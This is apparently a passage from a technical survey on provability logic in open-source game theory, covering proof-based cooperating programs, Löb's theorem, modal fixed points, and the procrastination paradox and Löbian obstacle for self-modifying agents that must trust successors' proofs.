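Proof search determines the outcome of the copying loop. By Löb's theorem, two FairBots cooperate, and so do two copies of DupocBot, the version with a search limit k, if k is large enough. CupodBot reverses the roles of the two actions. It defects if it finds a proof of at most k characters that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates. Critch and colleagues observe that CupodBot seems nicer than DupocBot because it never defects against an opponent that cooperates. DupocBot instead guarantees that it never cooperates with an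 opponent that defects.

Yet two CupodBots defect against each other when k is large. The argument is the same as for two DupocBots, with cooperation and defection swapped. In both cases, the agents take the action for which their rule requires a proof.

Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members what two DupocBots would do. About 95% wrongly expected the proof searches to fail and the programs to defect.

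Critch and colleagues advise institutions to adopt DupocBot-like policies before becoming transparent. Their reason is that two organisations may cooperate only because they understand each other too poorly to predict a defection. If they then open their records to each other, each may become confident that the other will defect, and both predictions come true.

The result extends to an endless line of CupodBots with unlimited searches. If dₙ means "agent n defects", the rules are

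dₙ ↔ □dₙ₊₁ for every n.

This is the endless line of FairBots with defection in place of cooperation, so every agent defects. A single CooperateBot somewhere on the line makes every agent before it cooperate, but those after it still defect.

Proof search can produce an outcome that is not stable under the original rules. For the two agents that each do the opposite of the other, those rules require one cooperator and one defector. But if each agent cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other cooperates, both cooperate. If each cooperates only when it finds a proof that the other defects, both defect.

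### DupocBot against CupodBot

When FairBot meets CupodBot, FairBot needs a proof to cooperate and CupodBot needs a proof to defect. The result is easy to find if their searches are unlimited. FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that CupodBot's search fails, and CupodBot defects only if PA proves that FairBot's search fails. PA cannot prove that either search fails, so neither program finds the proof it needs. FairBot therefore defects and CupodBot cooperates.

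With a search limit k, PA *can* prove that a search fails, but perhaps not in a proof short enough for the other program to find. Critch and colleagues conjectured that the result would be the same, but left the problem open. Each program is the other with C and D exchanged, but they pointed out that the proof checker inside the programs does not exchange the two letters, which complicates an argument from symmetry.

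Duclaux and colleagues solved the problem in 2026 by using a proof system in which the symmetry is exact:

1. The system is PA with two extra constants, one for each action. An axiom says that one constant is 0 and the other is 1, but not which is which.
2. Exchanging the two constants throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length.
3. Exchanging C and D throughout DupocBot's code, including the statement it tries to prove, gives CupodBot's code, and vice versa.
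4. When the two programs meet, their searches therefore both succeed or both fail. If both succeed, DupocBot cooperates and CupodBot defects. If both fail, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.
5. Since the system proves only truths, DupocBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects. So both searches fail.

The argument works for every k and does not require knowing how long a proof of a failed search must be. It depends, however, on the symmetric proof system. If the axioms fixed C as 0 and D as 1, a statement and its mirror image could have proofs of slightly different lengths, and step 2 would no longer hold.

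The method also needs two programs that are mirror images of each other. Duclaux and colleagues describe CupodTrollBot, which defects if it finds a proof that its opponent's text is exactly CupodBot's, and otherwise cooperates. It cooperates with DupocBot only because its search for such a proof fails. It is not known whether DupocBot can prove within its limit that CupodTrollBot will cooperate, and so cooperate in return.

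The table shows the results for large k, with the payoffs used earlier in brackets.

| | Column submits DupocBot | Column submits CupodBot |
|---|---|---|
| Row submits DupocBot | C, C (2, 2) | D, C (3, 0) |
| Row submits CupodBot | C, D (0, 3) | D, D (1, 1) |

DupocBot earns more than CupodBot against either opponent. If players can choose only between these two programs, both should submit DupocBot, and they will then cooperate.

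In an endless line that alternates between FairBots and CupodBots, every proof search fails, because each agent would have to prove that the next agent's search fails. The FairBots therefore all defect and the CupodBots all cooperate. In a line of only one kind, every search succeeds, so FairBots all cooperate and CupodBots all defect.

### Whether different cooperators cooperate with one another

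*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) examines whether differently designed programs that cooperate with their own copies also cooperate with one another. It considers CliqueBot and four other programs: FairBot, PrudentBot, the ε-grounded FairBot (which runs its opponent instead of searching for proofs) and CIMCIC, which cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's.

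CIMCIC is the guarded version of van der Hoek and colleagues' more cautious rule. The guard solves the problem with DefectBot, because CIMCIC finds no proof and defects.

CliqueBot cooperates with none of the other four, since their texts differ from its own. Those four all cooperate with one another, under one condition. When FairBot plays the ε-grounded FairBot, let E be "the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates". If PA proves E, FairBot cooperates, and the ε-grounded FairBot then cooperates whether it does so immediately or copies FairBot's move. PA therefore proves □E → E, and by Löb's theorem it proves E. CIMCIC can prove its condition for cooperating without Löb's theorem, because the ε-grounded FairBot always cooperates with an opponent that cooperates.

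The condition concerns PrudentBot's check on how its opponent treats DefectBot. The ε-grounded FairBot sometimes cooperates even with DefectBot, so it would fail a test that requires it to defect with certainty. Oesterheld therefore changes the test to require defection with probability at least θ, where θ is at most 1 − ε. With ε = 0.1, for example, PrudentBot cooperates if θ is 0.9 but defects if θ is 0.95, in which case the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates only 10% of the time.

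Every pair of these four programs is also a program equilibrium if ε is small enough. The limit is 2/3 for the payoffs in the note and 1/2 for those used here. These results mostly assume unlimited proof searches, an assumption that matters most for PrudentBot.

Oesterheld considers only pairs, but the argument extends to an endless line in which FairBots alternate with ε-grounded FairBots and each program examines the next. Let A be "every agent cooperates". If PA proves A, every FairBot cooperates. Each ε-grounded FairBot either cooperates immediately or copies the next FairBot's action, so it cooperates too. PA therefore proves □A → A, and hence A. The two kinds of program check their neighbours in different ways, but unlike CupodBot, neither has a rule that requires a proof of defection.

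### Least and greatest fixed points in GL

In the modal μ-calculus, a logic with fixed-point operators, μx.φ(x) stands for the least solution of x ↔ φ(x) and νx.φ(x) for the greatest. If x occurs only outside boxes, replacing x in φ with "false" gives the least solution, and replacing it with "true" gives the greatest. For the equation x ↔ x, the least solution is defection and the greatest is cooperation.

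*On Modal µ-Calculus and Gödel-Löb Logic*, by Alberucci and Facchini, proves that the two solutions coincide in GL if x occurs only inside boxes and is never negated. The proof uses a game in which one player tries to show that a formula is true in a given world and the other that it is false. Whenever the players reach x, they return to the start of the formula. If this continues forever, the first player wins under ν and the second wins under μ, which is the only difference between the two operators.

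When two agents copy each other, the game never ends. "A cooperates because B does" leads to "B cooperates because A does", which leads back to the first claim. Each box moves the players to an earlier world, and in models of GL every path through earlier worlds ends. The game therefore always ends under a guarded rule, so μ and ν give the same answer.

Every formula that contains the new symbols is equivalent to an ordinary GL formula, so GL doesn't need them. Albert Visser and van Benthem, in *Modal Frame Correspondences and Fixed-Points*, derived this from the de Jongh-Sambin theorem, which provides solutions to guarded equations. *An Abstract Look at the Fixed-Point Theorem for Provability Logic* calls it striking that these solutions can be written in the same language as the equations. Van Benthem wrote that the general reason for this seemed unknown.

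Alberucci and Facchini give an explanation that does not rely on the earlier theorem. If x occurs once, inside a box and not negated, two substitutions are enough to find the solution. Consider an agent that cooperates if it finds a proof that both it and agent q cooperate, so that x ↔ □(x ∧ q). Replacing x with "true" in □(x ∧ q) gives □q. Replacing x with □q in the same formula gives □(□q ∧ q), which is equivalent to □q. The agent therefore cooperates exactly when PA proves that q does. Their method also covers rules with negated letters. For p ↔ ¬□p, it gives a longer formula that simplifies to "PA is consistent", the solution found earlier.

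A logic can lack any need for μ and ν even if least and greatest solutions differ. *Exponential Lower Bounds on Definable Fixed Points* notes that μ and ν also add nothing to Grz, a logic in which the box means "true and provable". Suppose each of two agents cooperates if and only if it is both true and provable that the other does:

p ↔ (q ∧ □q), q ↔ (p ∧ □p).

Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both solutions because each agent's rule also mentions the other agent outside the box operator. To guarantee a single solution, every reference to an agent has to be inside a box operator.

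### Provability and delay

The later modality ▷, which marks guarded self-reference in type theory, obeys a law much like Löb's. *Cyclic Henkin Logic* (2021) connects guarded recursion directly with GL by presenting a logic whose formulas can contain cycles. Adding D3, the principle that whatever is provable is provably provable, to this logic gives one that translates into GL and back without loss. One direction of the translation amounts to a version of the usual algorithm for solving guarded equations.

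GL and the logic of the topos of trees nevertheless differ in important ways. The table uses Clouston and Goré's definitions for the topos.

| | GL | Topos of trees |
|---|---|---|
| □p or ▷p is true now if | p is true in all earlier worlds | p is true at all earlier steps |
| "Not p" is true now if | p is false now | p is false now and at all earlier steps |
| How truth can change | in either direction | only from true to false |
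| Löb's axiom | □(□p → p) → □p | (▷p → p) → p |

The axiom for the topos is stronger. According to Litak, it is equivalent in constructive logic to the ordinary axiom together with p → □p, which says that whatever is true now was true at all earlier steps. *Lewis and Brouwer meet Strong Löb* includes this derivation:

1. Suppose □p → p.
2. Since whatever is true now was true earlier, □(□p → p).
3. By the ordinary axiom, □p.
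4. Lines 1 and 3 give p.

Step 2 fails in GL. If p is a contradiction, line 1 means that PA is consistent, which is true, but line 2 means that PA proves its own consistency, which is false.

Adding the strong axiom to GL would make the box useless, because everything would be provable. When p is a contradiction, the axiom implies that □⊥ is not false, so in classical logic □⊥ is true. The logic of the topos avoids this by giving up the law that every statement is either true or false. For example, if p is true for exactly three steps, then "p or not p" is also true for only three steps.

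Litak describes Frank Wolter and Michael Zakharyaschev's general method for translating constructive modal logics into classical ones with two boxes. In the topos, implication and ▷ both depend on the same order of steps, so one box is enough. To translate a formula from the topos into GL, we replace each letter p with p ∧ □p and each implication A → B with (A → B) ∧ □(A → B). Negation counts as an implication, so "not A" becomes "A is false and provably false".

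This changes what an agent does when its search fails. In GL, an agent with the rule p ↔ ¬□p cooperates because PA does not prove that it will. Under the translation of p ↔ ¬▷p, the agent cooperates only if PA also proves that the search fails. PA cannot prove this, so the agent defects. The same happens to CupodBot. The table shows whether the first agent named cooperates when searches are unlimited.

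| Match | GL: W₀, W₁, W₂ | Settles at | Topos: steps for which "it cooperates" is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | C, C, C | C | all |
| FairBot against DefectBot | C, D, D | D | 1 |
| CupodBot against CupodBot | D, D, D | D | 0 |
| FairBot against CupodBot | C, D, D | D | 1 |
| CupodBot against FairBot | D, C, C | C | 0 |
| CupodBot against CooperateBot | D, C, C | C | 0 |

The two logics give different results in the last two rows. Every statement of the form ▷p is true at the first step, because there are no earlier steps to check, so "not ▷p" is false at every step. An agent that cooperates only when a search fails can therefore never cooperate in the topos, even with CooperateBot. In GL, its row can change from D to C.

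The two logics must agree about guarded rules that use only "and", "or" and successful proofs. Both evaluate these connectives the same way at each step, so every agent has the same row in both. This holds for the endless line of FairBots as well as for finite groups. It also holds for an endless line of CupodBots if "defects" is the basic statement, because each CupodBot defects when it finds a proof.

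Both rows can agree and still be wrong about an infinite population if PA can verify each of its rules separately but not all of them together. The agents described earlier that check for contradictions in ZF are an example.

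## Endless chains of trust: can a proved outcome fail to happen?

An agent wants someone to press a button and does not care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing, in which case it faces the same choice at the next step with the same source code. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe how such an agent might reason. If it doesn't press now, then at the next step it will either press or have found an argument that it will press later still. Either way it will press eventually, so it can safely wait. But it reasons the same way at every step, so it never presses.

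This is the procrastination paradox. If we treat the agent at each step as a separate agent, we get another endless line, in which agent n leaves the task to agent n+1. Fallenstein and Soares were concerned with AI systems that rewrite themselves only after proving that the new version is safe. Such a system has to rely on the proofs its successor will find, and that successor on the proofs of the next.

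The reliance can also run backwards in time. In a parable from *Naturalistic trust among AIs*, a mathematician proves a theorem by citing her thesis advisor's proof, which cites the proof of the advisor's own advisor, and so on without end. Infinitely many people have proved the theorem, but nobody has given a reason to believe it.

### A theorem about endless trust

A theory T trusts a theory U if, for every formula φ, T proves "if U proves φ, then φ". If every theory in an infinite sequence T₀, T₁, T₂, … extends PA and trusts the next, then all of the theories have only non-standard models. This theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong appears in Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2013 report on the paradox.

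Non-standard models contain extra numbers larger than every ordinary number. A theory with only non-standard models proves something false about the ordinary numbers, even if it is consistent.

When a program can list the axioms of all the theories, the paradox itself gives a proof. Let Gₙ be the statement "some agent after agent n presses the button", and let agent n press the button unless Tₙ proves Gₙ.

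| Line | Tₙ proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | agent n+1 presses, or Tₙ₊₁ proves Gₙ₊₁ | agent n+1's rule |
| 2 | if agent n+1 presses, then Gₙ | agent n+1 comes after agent n |
| 3 | if Tₙ₊₁ proves Gₙ₊₁, then Gₙ₊₁ | Tₙ trusts Tₙ₊₁ |
| 4 | if Gₙ₊₁, then Gₙ | anyone after agent n+1 also comes after agent n |
| 5 | Gₙ | lines 1 to 4 |

This works for every n, so every agent finds its proof and nobody presses. Each Tₙ has therefore proved a false statement. Tₙ can also check the proof that any particular agent finds, so for each agent it proves that the agent does not press. Tₙ is ω-inconsistent, like the theory of Yablo's agents. In its non-standard models somebody presses the button, but at a time later than every ordinary number.

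Sequences of this kind exist. Łełyk and Walsh reproduce a construction of Albert Visser's in which Tₙ trusts Tₙ₊₁ unless some number up to n codes a proof of a contradiction in ZF. All these theories are consistent, but they prove that certain programs halt when those programs never do. *Waterfall Truth Predicates* applies a similar check to an endless series of truth predicates, and uses a Yablo list to argue that the result is also unsound.

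Without the check, the theories contradict themselves. Suppose PA can state in one sentence that every Tₙ consists of PA and the axioms by which it trusts Tₙ₊₁. In *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*, Stiennon presents a proof by Will Sawin and Benja Fallenstein that any two sequences of theories satisfying such a description have the same theorems. One sequence that satisfies it consists entirely of contradictory theories, because if Tₙ₊₁ proves everything, a theory that trusts it must also prove everything. Every other sequence that satisfies the description has the same theorems, so its theories are contradictory too.

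### Consistency is safer to prove than soundness

A theory can prove that the next one is consistent without trusting everything it proves. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, defines Tₙ as PA with one extra axiom:

If n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

For any particular n, PA can carry out the check, so Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. If ZFC (ZF with the axiom of choice) is consistent, so are all the theories. Their extra axioms are then true, so the theories are sound.

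Proving the next theory consistent also justifies a limited form of trust. Suppose Tₙ₊₁ proves "for every t, the world still exists at time t", and a program can check any single t. If the statement were false, the check would fail at some t. Tₙ₊₁ would then also prove that the check fails there, which would make it inconsistent. Since Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, it can conclude that the statement is true. An agent can therefore accept its successor's proof that a disaster will never happen. The same argument doesn't let it accept a proof that somebody will eventually press a button, because no single failed check would refute that claim.

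Stronger forms of trust reach a limit quickly. A theory is 1-consistent if it never proves a false statement of the form "there is an m such that …", where a program can check the part marked "…". The 2-consistent theories mentioned earlier also never prove a false statement of the form "there is an m such that, for every x, …".

| What each theory proves about the next | What is possible in a computable endless sequence |
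|---|---|
| it is consistent | all the theories are sound |
| it is 1-consistent | all the theories are 1-consistent |
| it is 2-consistent | the theories cannot all be 2-consistent |
| whatever it proves is true | all the theories are consistent, but none is sound |

The button argument explains the third row. "Agent m presses" means that no number x codes a certain proof, so Gₙ has the form "there is an m such that, for every x, …". Line 3 needs only the assumption that Tₙ₊₁ is 2-consistent, and the conclusion is that Tₙ is not 2-consistent.

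In the second row, the task does get done if the agents' searches have computable limits. Let agent n press unless it finds a proof of Gₙ within its limit. A program can now check whether any given agent presses, so the five lines require only 1-consistency. Each Tₙ again proves Gₙ, but this time Gₙ is true, because Tₙ is 1-consistent. Infinitely many agents therefore press the button. For each of them, there is a proof that a later agent will press, but it is too long to find within the agent's limit.

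### Two solutions without a uniform description

Fallenstein's theories also show what a uniform description contributes to uniqueness. Let pₙ be the denial of Tₙ's extra axiom, which says that n passes the check and Tₙ₊₁ is inconsistent. Tₙ₊₁ is inconsistent exactly when PA refutes its extra axiom, or in other words when PA proves pₙ₊₁. Because PA can verify the check for any particular n, it proves

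pₙ ↔ □pₙ₊₁

for each n separately. These are the rules of the endless line of FairBots, but if ZFC is consistent, every pₙ is false. Apart from using ZFC instead of ZF, the agents are the defectors described earlier that check for contradictions before searching.

Setting every pₙ to the same sentence that PA proves, such as 0 = 0, also satisfies the rules. So when PA can verify the rules only one at a time, they have at least two solutions, universal cooperation and universal defection, and the separate rules don't favor either. Only a uniform description of the FairBot rule would exclude universal defection.

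### An oracle that predicts a press that never comes

The paradox also arises without proofs. In a version with a reflective oracle, program Aᵢ outputs 1 if agent i presses the button, and program Bᵢ is meant to output 1 if agent i or any later agent presses it. Let aᵢ and bᵢ be the probabilities that Aᵢ and Bᵢ output 1.

Agent i asks the oracle whether Bᵢ₊₁ outputs 1 with probability greater than 1, and presses if the answer is no. No probability is greater than 1, but a reflective oracle may still answer yes when the probability exactly equals the threshold. The agent's rule therefore gives:

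- aᵢ = 1 if bᵢ₊₁ < 1;
- aᵢ can be anything from 0 to 1 if bᵢ₊₁ = 1.

The agent has to press if there is any chance that no later agent will. If a later press is certain, the agent may press or not.

The equation for Bᵢ is the usual one for "at least one of two independent events":

bᵢ = 1 − (1 − aᵢ)(1 − bᵢ₊₁).

Bᵢ cannot run all the later agents, because it would never finish if none of them pressed. Instead, it uses the oracle to produce a 1 with the right probability. It asks the oracle whether that probability exceeds ½, then tosses a coin. On heads, it outputs the oracle's answer. On tails, it asks about ¼ or ¾, depending on the last answer, and tosses again. The procedure takes two tosses on average, so Bᵢ halts with probability 1 whatever the agents do.

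Suppose bᵢ were less than 1 for some i. By the second equation, bᵢ₊₁ would also be less than 1. Agent i would then have to press, which would make bᵢ equal to 1. This is a contradiction, so every bᵢ is 1, and the oracle has to predict that somebody from agent i onwards will press. But when every bᵢ is 1, the first rule lets every agent do nothing, and setting every aᵢ to 0 satisfies both equations.

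The oracle is right about the programs, since each Bᵢ outputs 1, but Bᵢ does so only because Bᵢ₊₁ does, which outputs 1 because Bᵢ₊₂ does, and so on. If nobody presses, the second equation reduces to bᵢ = bᵢ₊₁, which is the endless line of copiers again. The value 0 would describe what the agents do, but their own rule forces the value 1 on the oracle.

On a finite line, some agent must press. The last agent, N, has no successors, so the probability that someone after it presses is 0, and its rule makes it press. All the earlier agents may then do nothing. If they do, the only press moves further down the line as N grows, and in the limit no agent presses, even though every bᵢ is still 1.

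### Why the FairBots do cooperate

In the endless line of FairBots, PA proves that every agent cooperates, and every agent does. A FairBot cooperates when it finds its proof, whereas an agent in the button problem does nothing when it finds one, because it has proved that someone else will act. The FairBots' proof also covers each agent's own action, while Gₙ is only the statement that some later agent will act.

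PA is sound, so any outcome it proves about the agents will happen. The FairBots don't need PA to prove its own soundness, because the argument from Löb's theorem uses only their rules.

If the agents facing the button all use PA, agent n presses it unless PA proves Gₙ. This rule has the same solution as the first provability version of Yablo's rule, so "agent n presses" is equivalent to "PA is consistent" for every n. Everyone therefore presses at once, and no agent can prove that anybody will.

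The drawback is that an agent using PA cannot justify some harmless decisions. Suppose it wants to replace itself with a version that acts only on what PA proves. It could naturally argue that the new version's actions will be safe because whatever PA proves is true, but PA cannot prove that everything it proves is true. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle. Fallenstein and Soares describe it as how ZFC, their example of a trusted theory, solves the procrastination paradox, since an agent that cannot justify waiting has to press the button.

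### Self-trust that depends on the order of a search

Löb's theorem sometimes lets agents that share a theory rely on one another after all. In the next example, agent n can quit, explode or continue:

- Quitting gives it 0.
- Exploding gives it −10.
- Continuing gives it 2⁻ⁿ plus whatever agent n+1 gets.

If nobody ever quits or explodes, agent n gets 2⁻ⁿ + 2⁻ⁿ⁻¹ + …, or 2¹⁻ⁿ in total. Continuing is therefore best if the agent can rely on later agents not to explode. Each agent has a finite list of claims of the form "this action is worth at least u", ordered from the highest u to the lowest. It searches for a PA proof of each claim in turn and takes the action named in the first one it proves.

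Suppose PA proves that the first claim on every agent's list is that continuing is worth at least some u below 2¹⁻ⁿ. Then they all continue. If PA proved that everyone continues, it would also prove each agent's first claim, so every agent's first search would succeed and everyone would continue. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that everyone continues.

Now suppose agent n+1 first considers the claim that exploding is worth at least −5. The claim is false, so the agent's search for a proof fails and it does not explode. But if PA were inconsistent, the search would succeed. PA cannot rule this out, so it cannot prove that agent n+1 won't explode. As far as PA can show, continuing may be worth as little as 2⁻ⁿ − 10, which is never more than −9. If agent n's list includes the claim that quitting is worth at least 0, agent n finds a proof of that claim before any proof about continuing,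 and it quits.

The danger arises only in the hypothetical case where PA is inconsistent and agent n+1 considers the wrong claim first. If it first considered whether quitting was worth some small positive amount, the chain could survive, because an inconsistent PA would make agent n+1 quit and agent n would still get 2⁻ⁿ. So even when two agents have the same goals and the same theory, their predecessors may be able to rely on one but not the other because the two search in different orders.

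Fallenstein and Soares found a related problem in the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself after proving that the rewrite is better than staying unchanged. If the machine's theory were inconsistent, the unchanged machine could prove anything, and might happen to adopt the best possible plan. The machine cannot rule this out, so it cannot prove that any rewrite is strictly better.

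### Does an infinite chain matter?

One objection to the paradox is that nobody could pass a task on forever in a finite world. Many ways of reasoning break down in infinite decision problems, so it may be unreasonable to require correct answers there. A more technical criticism is that the agent shows that if the task gets done after step n+1, it gets done after step n, but never establishes a first case from which the conclusion could follow. The paradox disappears if the agents' reliance on one another has to end somewhere.

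Defenders reply that a person sees at once that someone has to press the button, even on an endless line. A theory of reasoning that misses this leaves out something people understand, and should not be relied on for systems that have to reason about their successors. Fallenstein and Soares add that the argument needs only enough trust in the next agent. The same paradox arises in a system that Paul Christiano and colleagues designed to avoid the Löbian obstacle by using probabilities instead of proofs.

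The technical criticism is right about the error, but the error can still do harm in a finite world. An agent decides whether to wait based on its model of the future, not on how long the world lasts. Suppose the world ends after a million steps but the agents' model has no last step. Each of the million agents can then find the same argument for waiting, and the world ends with the button unpressed. A finite world protects the agents only if they know it is finite and use this in their reasoning.

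### Successions that have to end

The simplest remedy is to give each agent a weaker theory than its predecessor's. Fallenstein and Soares let T₀ be ZFC and each Tₙ₊₁ add trust in Tₙ. An agent that starts with T₇ can hand over to one that uses T₆, and so on down to T₀. The first seven agents may leave the button to a successor, but the eighth has no successor it can trust, so it presses the button.

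This removes the paradox because the chain has a last member from which to argue backwards. It also limits the system to seven rewrites, which Fallenstein and Soares find unsatisfactory. Starting with a higher number makes the chain longer but still finite. The first agent could use a theory that trusts every Tₙ and leave the choice of a number to its successor, but once a number is chosen, it falls with each rewrite. A well-founded order allows no endless descent, so no such scheme can support an endless succession of agents.

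In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study agents that maximise expected utility instead of proving that their actions meet a standard. They credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle from Löb's theorem does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong did not show that such agents would preserve their properties from one version to the next, and Demski and colleagues sketch some first results of this kind.

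### Making delay costly

The other main remedy is to change the goal. If pressing the button at step t is worth 0.9ᵗ, pressing at step 0 is worth 1 and waiting is worth at most 0.9. An agent that waits only if waiting is at least as good as pressing will press immediately, however much it trusts its successors.

Discounting also helps when there is some reason to wait. "Somebody will press the button" has no deadline, but with discounting, a payoff of at least ½ requires somebody to press by step 6, since 0.9⁶ is about 0.53 and 0.9⁷ is about 0.48. A program can check this by looking at seven steps. More generally, the payoffs have to be continuous at infinity, which means that what happens sufficiently late can make only a small difference. Capucci and colleagues used this condition for endless games.

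Fallenstein and Soares combine discounting with Fallenstein's sequence of sound theories. An agent compares the total discounted utility of a new action with that of a safe default. The new action is at least as good exactly if, for every pair of times T and T′, its utility up to T plus the most that later steps could add is at least the default's utility up to T′. If the utilities are computable, a program can check each comparison. The claim then has the same form as "the world still exists at every time t", so an agent using one theory can accept a proof of it in the next theory, and agents can hand over to successors forever without running out of theories.

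A variant of the earlier chain shows that neither part of this solution is enough alone. Suppose an explosion at agent m subtracts only 10 × 2⁻ᵐ instead of 10, so that late explosions matter little, and an agent explodes only if it proves a false claim about how much exploding is worth. If every agent uses PA, agent 0 still cannot rule out an explosion at agent 1, which would leave agent 0 with 1 − 5 = −4, so it quits.

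With Fallenstein's theories, agent 0 can prove that T₁ is consistent, and therefore that agent 1 will not explode. T₁ proves the same about T₂, and agent 0 can accept that proof, so it can rule out an explosion at agent 2 as well. The worst remaining case is an explosion at agent 3, which gives agent 0

1 + ½ + ¼ − 10/8 = 0.5.

Continuing is therefore provably better than quitting, even though agent 0 has proved nothing about agent 3 or any later agent. If an explosion reduced utility by 10 no matter when it happened, agent 0 would need a single proof about all its successors, but the theories provide such assurances only for one successor at a time.

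Discounting also has a drawback, because it rules out some goals that people seem to have. Continuity implies that, for some large t, a flourishing civilisation that lasts t years and then dies out is almost as good as one that lasts forever. If someone rejects this for every t, no continuous payoff can represent their goal, so the remedy does not apply to them.
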